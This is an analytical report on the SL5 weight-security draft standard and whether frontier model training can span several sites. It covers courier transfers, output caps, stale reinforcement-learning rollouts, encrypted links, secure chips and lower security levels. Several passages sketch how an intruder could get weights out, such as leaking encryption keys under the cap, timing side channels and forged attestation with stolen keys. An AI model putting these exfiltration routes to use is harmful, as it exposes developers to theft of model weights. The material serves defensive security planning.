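The main difficulty is that every site needs full SL5 protection. If two employees with the highest clearance have to be present around the clock, each site needs 2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4 full-time staff for this duty alone, before allowing for holidays and illness. Each copy of the weights is also another target, and an attacker needs to steal only one. If every site has an independent 1% chance per year of having its weights stolen, ten sites have a 9.6% chance per year of at least one theft.

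Updates also take time to arrive. If the developer discovers a jailbreak and trains a corrected model, a 12-hour courier trip would leave the other sites running the flawed version for at least another half day. If the correction fits in a 2.6-gigabyte adapter, it could leave the first enclave in about six hours at 1 megabit per second. At the stricter cap of 25,000 bits per second, it would take almost ten days, so the courier would be much faster.

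### Separating the learner from the rollout machines

In reinforcement learning, a group of machines called the learner changes the weights, while the rollout machines only read them. Developers often put the two on separate clusters, and rollouts take most of the computing. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the rollout machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the learner, or 82% of the total. Moving rollouts to other sites would therefore spread most of the work, but each of those sites would need a weight enclave because every rollout machine needs the weights.

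The data flowing in the two directions differ greatly in size. The learner sends out new weights, which take up 2 terabytes per update for the example model. The rollout machines send back text and scores. At one million tokens per second and 17 bits per token, the text comes to

10⁶ × 17 × 86,400 / 8 ≈ 1.84 × 10¹¹ bytes a day

or 184 gigabytes. This fits easily on one drive, but it needs 17 megabits per second, which is 17 times a cap of 1 megabit per second. Both flows count against a cap because both leave an enclave that contains the weights.

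A smaller run could send its rollouts over the network. Each step of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts. If each were 10,000 tokens long, the longest the team aimed for, the text of one step would be 87 megabytes. Sending it out of an enclave would take 12 minutes at 1 megabit per second, or about eight hours at 25,000 bits per second.

The rollout site can also discard attempts that teach the model nothing. INTELLECT-2 used GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. The learner gives each attempt an advantage,

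A = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes the attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a score of 1, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. Jaghouar and colleagues filtered out such groups, and an enclave could do this before sending anything.

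Some training methods need the probability the model gave to each chosen token as well as the text. If the rollout machines return these probabilities at 2 bytes each, the daily volume rises from 184 to 356 gigabytes. INTELLECT-2 avoided this by having the learner calculate the probabilities itself, because the values from the rollout software were numerically unstable.

Mixture-of-experts models can require sending far more data. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the model sends a token to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Small rounding differences can make the learner choose different experts than the rollout machines did, which disturbs training. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, describes a remedy in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026): the rollout machines return their choice of experts for every token in every such layer, and the learner reuses most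 of these choices. If the example model has 100 such layers and picks 8 of 256 experts in each, recording the choices takes 100 × 8 × 8 = 6,400 bits per token, or 69 terabytes a day at a million tokens per second. Couriers could still carry that, but it is about 35 times the size of the weights.

A compromised rollout site could also damage the model by sending back false rollouts. INTELLECT-2 faced the same risk because it accepted rollouts from volunteers' computers. Its software recorded a fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens, and a trusted machine with the same weights recalculated a sample of these fingerprints. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. A learner's enclave could check rollouts from another site in the same way, although this would not catch false scores.

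### What stale rollouts do to training

The learner keeps changing the weights while rollouts are in transit, so it learns from rollouts that an older version of the model produced. Reinforcement learning should strengthen or weaken what the current model tends to do, but an old rollout may contain mistakes the model no longer makes or lack methods it has since learned.

The usual correction compares how likely each token is under the new and old weights:

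ρ = probability under the new weights / probability under the old weights

If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the old model chose it and now has 0.30, then ρ = 1.5. The learner multiplies the token's advantage, A, by ρ, but limits the effect by clipping. For each token it uses the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good attempt has become 20% more likely than it was under the old model, making it even more likely doesn't increase this value.

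Ordinary clipping doesn't limit ρ from above when the advantage is negative. If the probability of a token in a bad attempt has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, then ρ = 50, and this one token can change the weights hugely. Jaghouar and colleagues found that such cases were a major cause of instability, especially in larger models. They capped ρ at 4 for these tokens, which made training much more stable.

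Their correction covers only the weight changes within a single step, because the learner takes the "old" probabilities from its own weights at the start of that step. To correct for older rollouts, a learner needs the probabilities under the weights that produced those rollouts. It could keep those weights on a drive in its own enclave and recalculate the probabilities there, which takes extra computing but no network traffic.

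Small differences also multiply over long attempts. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new weights, the whole attempt is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 times more likely. A correction based on whole attempts can then depend almost entirely on a few of them. *GEPO* (2025) describes a method for training across distant sites that reduces this problem by averaging over a group of attempts when calculating the correction.

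Corrections reduce the harm from stale rollouts but don't remove it. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as rollouts got older, training became less stable and the model's choices became less varied, so it explored fewer new solutions. The paper proposes adjusting the clipping limits during training. For mixture-of-experts models, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that stable training on older rollouts required both clipping and reusing expert choices. The 69 terabytes a day may therefore be hard to avoid for these models.

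### What the experiments found

INTELLECT-2 is the best-documented run of this kind over the public internet. In it, the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model. The learner ran on one trusted cluster, and volunteers around the world produced the rollouts. Sending them the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, while the learner needed about 22 minutes per step. The rollouts came from weights two steps old, and each step had eight updates.

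Before the main run, the team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rollouts up to four steps old. Its rewards rose as fast as in training without delay. The 32-billion-parameter model improved only slightly on the model it started from, from 76.6% to 78.8% on one mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a coding test. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They did not train the 32-billion-parameter model without delay for comparison, so these scores don't show how much the delay mattered.

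Later systems use the same division between one central learner and distant rollout machines. *ECHO-2* (2026) reports that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed as well as when trained at a single site. *AuroraRL* (2026) allows rollouts to be at most one step behind the learner.

Composer 2 shows that the division also works at the size of the example model. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor produced its rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster downloaded new weights from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the learner. But Cursor sent out an update after every training step, so this run isn't evidence that training can tolerate a day's delay.

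*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) deliberately trained a model of 8 billion parameters on older rollouts by making 4, 8 or 16 updates from each batch. With all three training methods tested, average accuracy fell as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16. A new correction improved the results for each number of updates, but they still got worse as the rollouts became staler.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for couriers. In one experiment, the researchers generated a single set of rollouts and never refreshed it. A model trained on this set with 1,259 small-batch updates averaged 44.2 on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.9 for one trained with 157 larger-batch updates. Old rollouts can therefore remain useful for a long time. But the comparison doesn't show that they are as good as fresh ones, and the study found that occasional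 fresh rollouts were still important.

| Experiment | Model size | Staleness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, preliminary test | 1.5 billion | Up to 4 steps | Same rewards as without delay |
| INTELLECT-2, main run | 32 billion | 2 steps of 8 updates each | Small gains in mathematics and coding; no comparison without delay |
| *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* | 8 billion | 4 to 16 updates per batch of rollouts | Accuracy fell as the number rose |
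| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | New weights sent after every step | Large gains over the starting model; no comparison without delay |

### How stale would rollouts be with a daily courier?

The answer depends on how long a training step takes. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a rollout time of 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step, for Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. A step therefore took about 3.9 hours, and the learner could do about six a day. INTELLECT-2's steps took 22 minutes, which allows about 65 a day.

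Suppose a courier takes new weights to the rollout site once a day and each trip takes 12 hours. The site starts using the weights when they are 12 hours old and continues until the next delivery, 24 hours later. The rollouts then travel back for 12 hours, and the learner works through them over the following day, when the weights that produced them are between two and three days old.

At Kimi K2's pace, this would make the rollouts 12 to 18 steps old. That is several times the four steps that did no harm in the INTELLECT-2 test, but a careful correction might make it workable at some loss of quality. At INTELLECT-2's pace, the rollouts would be 130 to 200 steps old, far beyond anything in the table. Faster software makes the problem worse because it fits more steps into a day. Jiang and colleagues also cite a system that cuts Kimi K2's rollout time to 8,267 seconds, which would allow eight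 to nine steps a day.

Sending the rollouts back over the network would help if they fit under the cap. They would then be 12 to 36 hours old, or three to nine steps at Kimi K2's original pace. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a recommended limit of eight steps for training with delayed rollouts, so this would be close to established practice. The learner's site could also produce some rollouts with fresh weights and mix them with the older ones.

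None of these results comes from a test with a day's delay at the scale of the example model. Larger models may also tolerate less delay. In INTELLECT-2's preliminary experiments, smaller models stayed stable while both 32-billion-parameter models became increasingly unstable.

### Would daily synchronisation work?

Thiergart and colleagues don't explain how their speculative idea of exchanging gradients by courier every day would work for reinforcement learning.

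Taken literally, it would mean one update a day. Each site would produce rollouts from the same weights, calculate a gradient and send it by courier. The developer would average the gradients and update every copy. If the sites waited for each update, the rollouts would never be stale, but training would be extremely slow. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their models for 400 steps, which would take more than a year at one step a day. Using a huge number of rollouts for each update would hardly make up for having so few updates.

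A more promising version would give each site its own learner and rollout machines. Each site would update its copy of the model several times a day, and couriers would exchange the accumulated changes, as in DiLoCo. Miahi and Belilovsky tested DiLoCo for reinforcement learning with four learners and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The learners exchanged changes every eight steps, or every four for one of the models. In most cases, the results were close to ordinary training. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first demonstration that DiLoCo works for reinforcement learning of language models.

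At Kimi K2's pace, a day has about six steps, which is between the two intervals tested. A 12-hour trip would make each update about three steps late. In pre-training, updates up to ten steps late did little harm, although that experiment used a small model. The standard's suggestion therefore looks much more realistic for reinforcement learning with long steps than for pre-training, where a day has 8,640 steps.

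The comparison assumes only one update per step. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per step and 65 steps a day, so its learners would make more than 500 updates between daily exchanges.

Miahi and Belilovsky could not make the intervals between learners' exchanges much longer because their rollout machines got new weights only at those exchanges. Complete sites would avoid this problem, since each learner could refresh the rollout machines in its own enclave after every step. The copies at different sites would still drift apart, and it is unclear how much drift reinforcement learning can tolerate.

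### Could smaller weight updates pass under the cap?

Each reinforcement learning update changes most weights too little to matter at the precision that rollout machines use. BF16, the common 2-byte format, has only 8 significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. A weight there that changes by 0.000003 per update would need about 1,300 updates in the same direction to move from one value to the next. The learner keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, but the rollout machines need a new value only when the rounded weight changes.

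Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weight values stayed the same from one training step to the next. By sending only the changed values, they cut an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, a 130-fold reduction. The rollout machines still end up with exactly the same weights as they would from a full copy. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut updates by a factor of about 60 to 101 for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Cursor's updates for Composer 2 compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".

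Storing the weights at 1 byte each makes the updates even smaller. In one run with a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that only 0.0655% of the values changed per update at this precision, compared with 0.61% in BF16. If the same share held for the example model, 655 million values would change. Each would need 8 bits for its new value and about 12 for its position, so the update would be 1.6 gigabytes.

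| Update for the example model | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 25,000 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 185 days | 20 years |
| Changed values, 100-fold reduction | 20 GB | 44 hours | 74 days |
| Changed values, if Composer 2's "handful" means 5 GB | 5 GB | 11 hours | 19 days |
| Adapter | 2.6 GB | 5.8 hours | 9.6 days |
| Changed values at 1 byte per weight | 1.6 GB | 3.6 hours | 6.1 days |

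Under the strict cap, even the smallest update takes days, so a courier is faster. Under a looser cap of 1 megabit per second, a 5-gigabyte update takes about as long as the courier's trip. Only the 1.6-gigabyte update could leave within one of Kimi K2's 3.9-hour steps, and it would use almost all the bandwidth. At that rate, an intruder could also send out a compressed copy of the full weights in 46 days.

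The number of rollout sites makes little difference to these times. In one of Jiang and colleagues' designs, the learner sends each update across the boundary only once, and machines on the other side pass it on. A developer could do the same with encrypted updates in the wider SL5 Network. Each update can be applied only to the version immediately before it, so an enclave that misses one must first get the missing update or receive a full copy of the weights by courier.

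Training an adapter keeps every update small, however much the adapter changes. However, it restricts what reinforcement learning can change in the model.

Exchanges between learners are harder to shrink. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky reduced the changes accumulated over eight steps from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes. At the same ratio, the example model's changes would take up about 230 gigabytes. Sending them would take three weeks at 1 megabit per second, so the daily scheme would still need couriers.

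### Tasks with tools

Many reinforcement learning tasks now require the model to use software, such as a code editor, a browser or a set of tests. Cursor gave each of Composer 2's tasks its own virtual machine with a full programming environment, and ran these virtual machines on clusters separate from the learner and the rollout machines. A single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

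These environments run code the model has just written, so a developer would have to keep them outside the enclave, on the same kind of confined machines as the model's research experiments. Every command to a tool would then leave the enclave and count against the cap, but the tool's reply would not count because it travels inward.

Suppose 100,000 attempts run at once, and each sends a 200-token command every 30 seconds. The commands total about 670,000 tokens per second, or 11 megabits per second, even if all the model's reasoning stays inside. A cap of 1 megabit per second would allow about 8,800 attempts at once, and a cap of 25,000 bits per second would allow about 220. Such a cap would limit attempts even if the developer has only one site. More enclaves would allow more attempts, but they would also let an intruder send out the weights faster.

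Mathematics problems avoid most of this traffic, because a signed program inside the enclave can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Such problems made up 259,000 of INTELLECT-2's 285,000 tasks. Long programming tasks are much harder to keep inside the enclave, because their environments would run unreviewed code next to the weights.

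## Could encrypted links or secure chips replace the one-site rule?

Neither encrypted links nor secure chips can replace the one-site rule yet. Good encryption could probably keep outsiders from reading the traffic between two enclaves, but it does little against an intruder who already controls one of them. Chips that hide the weights from their operators could in principle help with both problems, but the ones on sale still have security gaps. A developer could also choose a lower security level, which might avoid the rule but would give weaker protection against states.

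### Why does the standard allow some long links and forbid others?

The draft SL5 standard seems inconsistent about distance. Two facilities on the wider SL5 Network may be a continent apart if their traffic passes through at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies. But the draft forbids any direct link between weight enclaves, however many encryptors protect it.

One reason for the difference is that a state might tap the cable and find a way to read the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several approved encryptors in a row. The same doubt applies to the wider network, but less is at stake there because the link to the San Francisco office carries only answers, code and research plans. A spy who reads a training link gets the gradients, which are enough to rebuild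 the current model if the spy also has an earlier copy.

The outbound cap is probably another reason, although the draft doesn't state this. A link that carries the example model's gradients every 10 seconds needs 1.6 terabits per second. At that speed, the complete weights could leave in 10 seconds, whether or not they were encrypted. Better encryption would protect against interception but wouldn't make up for losing the cap.

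Encrypted drives raise both problems too, since one drive can carry all the weights out of an enclave, but the standard permits them. The difference from a link is that people have to approve and guard each trip, and they would notice a missing drive, whereas a tapped cable may go unnoticed. Staff can also stop sending drives as soon as they suspect a break-in, but a fast link could carry out the weights before anyone looked at the alarm.

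### How good is the encryption?

Thiergart and colleagues require encryptors that meet at least Level 3 (of four) in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A Level 3 device must resist physical tampering and check the identity of each person who operates it. Type 1 devices, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified information, meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The task force hasn't decided whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

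Using encryptors from two makers follows the NSA's "Rule of Two", which the agency applies when it protects classified data with commercial products. If a state has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each encryptor, and the flaws are independent, it has a 1% chance of getting through both.

But the flaws may not be independent, because two encryptors from different makers could both follow the same flawed standard. RAND's 2024 report lists several flaws in shared standards. An export version of the encryption in TETRA, a radio system that police forces use around the world, limited the key to 32 bits. That allows about 4.3 billion keys, and a computer testing a billion per second could try them all in less than five seconds. The weakness dated from 1995 but became public only in 2023. RAND also cites reports that the NSA placed a backdoor in a widely known random-number generator.

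Repairs to software flaws may also come too late. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, says the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An air-gapped site needs time to bring in and test an update, so it might have to shut down the link until the repair is ready.

Neither certification guarantees a particular speed. If one encryptor handles 100 gigabits per second in each direction, the example model's gradients would need 16 parallel lines. With two encryptors at each end of every line, that makes 64 devices. A training method that exchanges updates every 500 steps would need only 3.2 gigabits per second, which fits on one line with four devices. Encryption speed is therefore mostly a matter of cost for two sites. It would be a much bigger obstacle for Epoch AI's 10 GW plan, where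 a single link of 6 petabits per second would need 60,000 such lines.

Reliability may be harder to achieve. A secure encryptor should fail closed, meaning it stops all traffic if it breaks down. If each of the 64 devices works 99.9% of the time, all 64 work at once only 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 94% of the time. Spare lines would help, but Thiergart and colleagues have yet to work out how to provide backups for such devices.

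### What could an intruder at one end do?

Suppose an intruder has taken over machines in one enclave and a partner is tapping the cable outside. The partner can record all the traffic but can't read it without the encryption keys. Under a cap of 25,000 bits per second, the intruder could send out two 256-bit keys, or 512 bits, in about 0.02 seconds.

The link therefore weakens the cap even if nobody can break the encryption, because a thief may only have to get 64 bytes past the cap instead of 2 terabytes. The same trick works with drives, but the partner also needs to steal or copy the drive.

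Changing the keys every hour would help little, since the intruder could send out the new ones just as quickly. A better defence is to create the keys inside the encryptors and never let the enclave's other machines read them. The intruder would then have to break into the encryptors. Level 3 devices are meant to resist this, but a state may know of flaws in them that the makers do not.

The intruder could also signal through the timing of the traffic. An encryptor hides what a message contains, but someone watching the cable may still see when data flows and when it pauses. If the partner could check for a pause a million times per second, each check would yield one bit. At that rate, 1 megabit per second, sending the full weights would take 185 days. Sending encrypted data at a constant rate, with filler when there is no real data to send, would close this channel.

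### Could a link lead only to another enclave?

A fixed link would avoid part of the problem. If the fibre ran directly between the two enclaves, and the encryptor at each end accepted traffic only from its partner, an intruder at the first site could send the weights at full speed, but only to a place that already has them. The two enclaves would in effect be one enclave in two buildings, with a single outbound cap covering both. If each had a cap of 25,000 bits per second before, the developer would have to halve both to keep the combined total at 25,000.

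This seems the best argument against a complete ban on links. The argument holds only if the second site is as secure as the first, because the traffic would include everything needed to update a copy of the model. A break-in could also spread along the link, and the developer would have to guard the cable or trust the encryptors completely. Even if the task force lifted its ban on direct links, a cable of 1,100 kilometres would still break the standard's rule that all enclave traffic outside a Red Zone must run through alarmed, hardened conduit.

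Keeping the link fixed for years may be difficult too. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top-secret networks find about 300 unintended communication events a year. RAND also describes attackers who disrupt an important service so that staff will bypass a defence to restore it. If a failed encryptor stopped a training run on hundreds of thousands of chips, staff would face the same pressure to bypass it. RAND's SL5 measures therefore put security well ahead of availability, even during a critical fault.

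No published test seems to show how well such a link would withstand a skilled attacker. The task force has asked for analysis of long-distance links and says new evidence may change its requirements.

### Can chips keep the weights secret from their operators?

Confidential computing protects the weights mainly at the chip rather than at the building. Only an accelerator that has passed attestation can decrypt them, and it does so in memory that the host computer cannot read.

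For training across two sites, the accelerators could attest to each other and encrypt their gradients before sending them off the chip. An intruder who controlled every ordinary computer at one site could still send 2 terabytes out over a fast link, but the data would be unreadable. If the chips worked perfectly, they would reduce the danger from both interception and the loss of the cap.

In 2024, the experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a good next step for protecting weights. They thought it was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. RAND includes it in SL4 "when available" and adds further isolation at SL5, rather than treating secure chips as a substitute for isolation.

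Current chips fall short of what the SL5 standard requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the ordinary processor to protect memory and check code. They want the accelerator to control both itself, so that a flaw in the processor cannot expose the weights. They also point out that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current designs don't prevent attackers from combining approved operations in harmful ways either. The task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

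Researchers have shown since 2025 that physical attacks work in practice. Someone with access to a server can place a device between the processor and its memory and observe or alter the encrypted data that passes between them. Some of these attacks recovered the secret keys that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports.

With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a secure one. The verifier receives a report with a valid signature and releases the decryption key. A developer can make this harder by accepting only the individual chips it has bought and keeping them in guarded buildings. But it still needs most of the physical security that confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

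Existing protected environments also scale poorly, according to Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues (2026), who propose a design for secure training in untrusted clouds. They add that large workloads remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. A large training run also tends to use the same type of chip throughout, so one unknown flaw could expose the model at every site. Developers can't easily reduce that risk by combining two makers' accelerators, as they can by putting two makers' encryptors in series.

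### Secure weight modules and the Weight Custody Manifest

A more specialised device might be easier to secure. Banks and other companies keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request without releasing it. In 2024, RAND recommended that developers build a similar device for AI, a secure weight module that would hold the weights, accept questions and return only answers.

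RAND proposed such devices mainly so that a model could serve users at SL5. Training would be harder because the modules would have to change the weights and exchange gradients over encrypted connections, and no gradient could ever leave a module in readable form. The example model also wouldn't fit in a small box, since its weights fill the memory of about ten accelerators. Gekker and colleagues describe the module as something still to be designed and built, so its security is untested.

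The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is further along but does less. It is an open standard for deciding when a machine may decrypt a model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a machine first requests a single-use challenge from a separate service, the key broker. The machine's processor, and its accelerator if the developer requires it, then signs a report that ties the challenge to the software it is running. The broker checks the signatures and whether anyone has revoked the machine's certificates. If the machine meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can open.

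OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it proves much less. The test suite's 91 checks all test the protocol's logic without verifying a real accelerator's signature.

OPAQUE designed the standard to protect developers whose customers run models on their own machines. A developer with several enclaves could use it to make a copied drive useless on any other hardware. But the standard controls only the release of the key, so it does not secure a training link or limit what leaves a site afterwards. Withdrawing permission later wouldn't recover weights that a thief had already decrypted. OPAQUE also acknowledges that the broker cannot distinguish a chip's signature from one an attacker made with a stolen key.

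### What would SL3 and SL4 allow?

A developer could avoid the one-site rule by aiming for a lower security level. RAND's SL3 control set, published in August 2026, is the most practical option so far. Its 262 controls address 31 attack methods that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. The controls adapt the same government catalogue that the SL5 standard builds on, and a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

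Under SL3 in RAND's 2024 report, a developer may keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places, with separate copies for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and the developer must limit the ability to make copies to at most 20 people. Weights may travel over a network if they are encrypted.

Under SL3, researchers can work with the weights in three ways: using functions that the security team has checked, running their own code on a system with a strict output limit, or working freely on an isolated network in a room where no electronic devices may enter or leave. For the second option, RAND suggests limiting output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which for the example model is 20 gigabytes, or about 5,000 bits per second. This is a fifth of the strict cap of 25,000 bits per second,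 but it applies only to the second option, not to every connection out of the site.

Training across sites therefore seems possible at SL3. Each site would have to be one of the approved locations, and it would need to be hard to copy the weights by misusing the training software. RAND doesn't discuss this case directly.

Moving down from SL5 to SL4 could leave the main obstacle to combining sites in place. RAND's overview of SL4 contains no single-facility rule, but it requires isolated storage, less communication with the outside and hardware limits on the rate of output. A terabit link between sites would exceed such a limit unless the developer drew the security boundary around both.

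| Level | Location of the weights | Network | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 | A few centrally managed places | Encrypted links allowed; isolation is one option | Strict if researchers run their own code |
| RAND's SL4 | Isolated storage; no one-site rule in the overview | Less communication, through special hardware | Enforced by hardware |
| RAND's SL5 | Completely isolated network, except for production use | External connections strictly limited | Enforced by hardware, as at SL4 |
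| SL5 draft standard | One facility per enclave | No direct links between enclaves | Enforced by hardware |

SL3 is not meant to stop attacks by states, but a developer might accept this for most of its models and reserve SL5 for a few. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one level before investing in the next. But if they need several levels within a few years, it recommends starting early on the measures that take longest. A developer could therefore design an SL5 building while carrying out an SL3 programme that finishes in a year.

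### What have developers committed to?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged in mid-2026 that the leading companies' security was roughly SL3, and cited a series of incidents at Anthropic as evidence that the company's basic security was weak. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group reportedly gained use of the model, which is different from stealing its weights. Keeping the weights in one building would not by itself have prevented the incident.

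Some of Anthropic's measures go further than SL3. According to its February 2026 risk report, the company allows only approved programs to run, which RAND lists at SL4. It also limits outgoing traffic, but it enforces the limit in its network, whereas SL4 would require enforcement in hardware. Its safety roadmap describes further security goals for about the next year, and according to the essay, there is a clear gap between those goals and the company's current position.

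OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, requires extra security during development for models that have reached or are likely to reach its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases them. This is the clearest commitment of its kind that the essay found, but the essay criticises the policy for giving little detail about what the extra measures are or when they would start.

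The essay mentions no promise by either company to reach SL5 or to keep weights at a single site. Security staff from both companies helped with the SL5 draft, but the task force says that thanking them doesn't imply they endorse all of it. Judging by the published commitments, developers in late 2026 are improving their defences step by step without accepting the one-site rule.

### Is SL5 worth its cost?

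The task force argues that developers can't wait for agreement about the threat, because secure buildings and chips take years and a company that starts only after its model becomes a target for a state will be too late. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 and does not ask them to use it for every model. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the next steps include a new version of the standard, guidance on putting it into practice, and cheaper designs developed with leading companies.

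RAND takes a more graded approach, offering SL3 as a target for the coming year and recommending purpose-built SL5 sites for a few sensitive uses, such as emergency response. Its 2024 report says the levels only help estimate how much security a given set of measures is likely to provide, and do not show how much a particular developer needs.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the parts of SL4 and SL5 that would slow research or change how people work together. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Experts who believed SL3 would stop every attacker had the strongest reason to call SL5 excessive. Those who believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation could also call it excessive, because the money would buy little protection.

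*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats threats from states as serious but warns against designing the strongest possible system without considering the people who have to use it. It predicts that proposals that ignore costs will lead to more inaction. For internal models that are riskier than a company's best public one, it recommends at least protection against ordinary state operations, which is about SL4. It also recommends that companies ask their staff which restrictions they could tolerate.

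A simple calculation shows why a company and a government may disagree. Stronger security is worth paying for if

reduction in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > cost of the security

Suppose SL5 costs a developer an extra $5 billion, including the delay to its research, and a theft would cause $50 billion of harm. SL5 is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. But if the developer would bear only $10 billion of the harm, SL5 has to reduce the chance by more than 50 points before the developer benefits. These amounts are invented, and nobody has published reliable estimates of the harm or the reduction in risk.

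Public money could close this gap. Gekker and colleagues call for governments to invest in security that individual companies can't justify commercially, and the experts they asked ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance. Their first choice was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Deterrence would let a company keep training across several sites, but it depends on identifying the attacker, and a state that copies a model unnoticed has little reason to fear a response.
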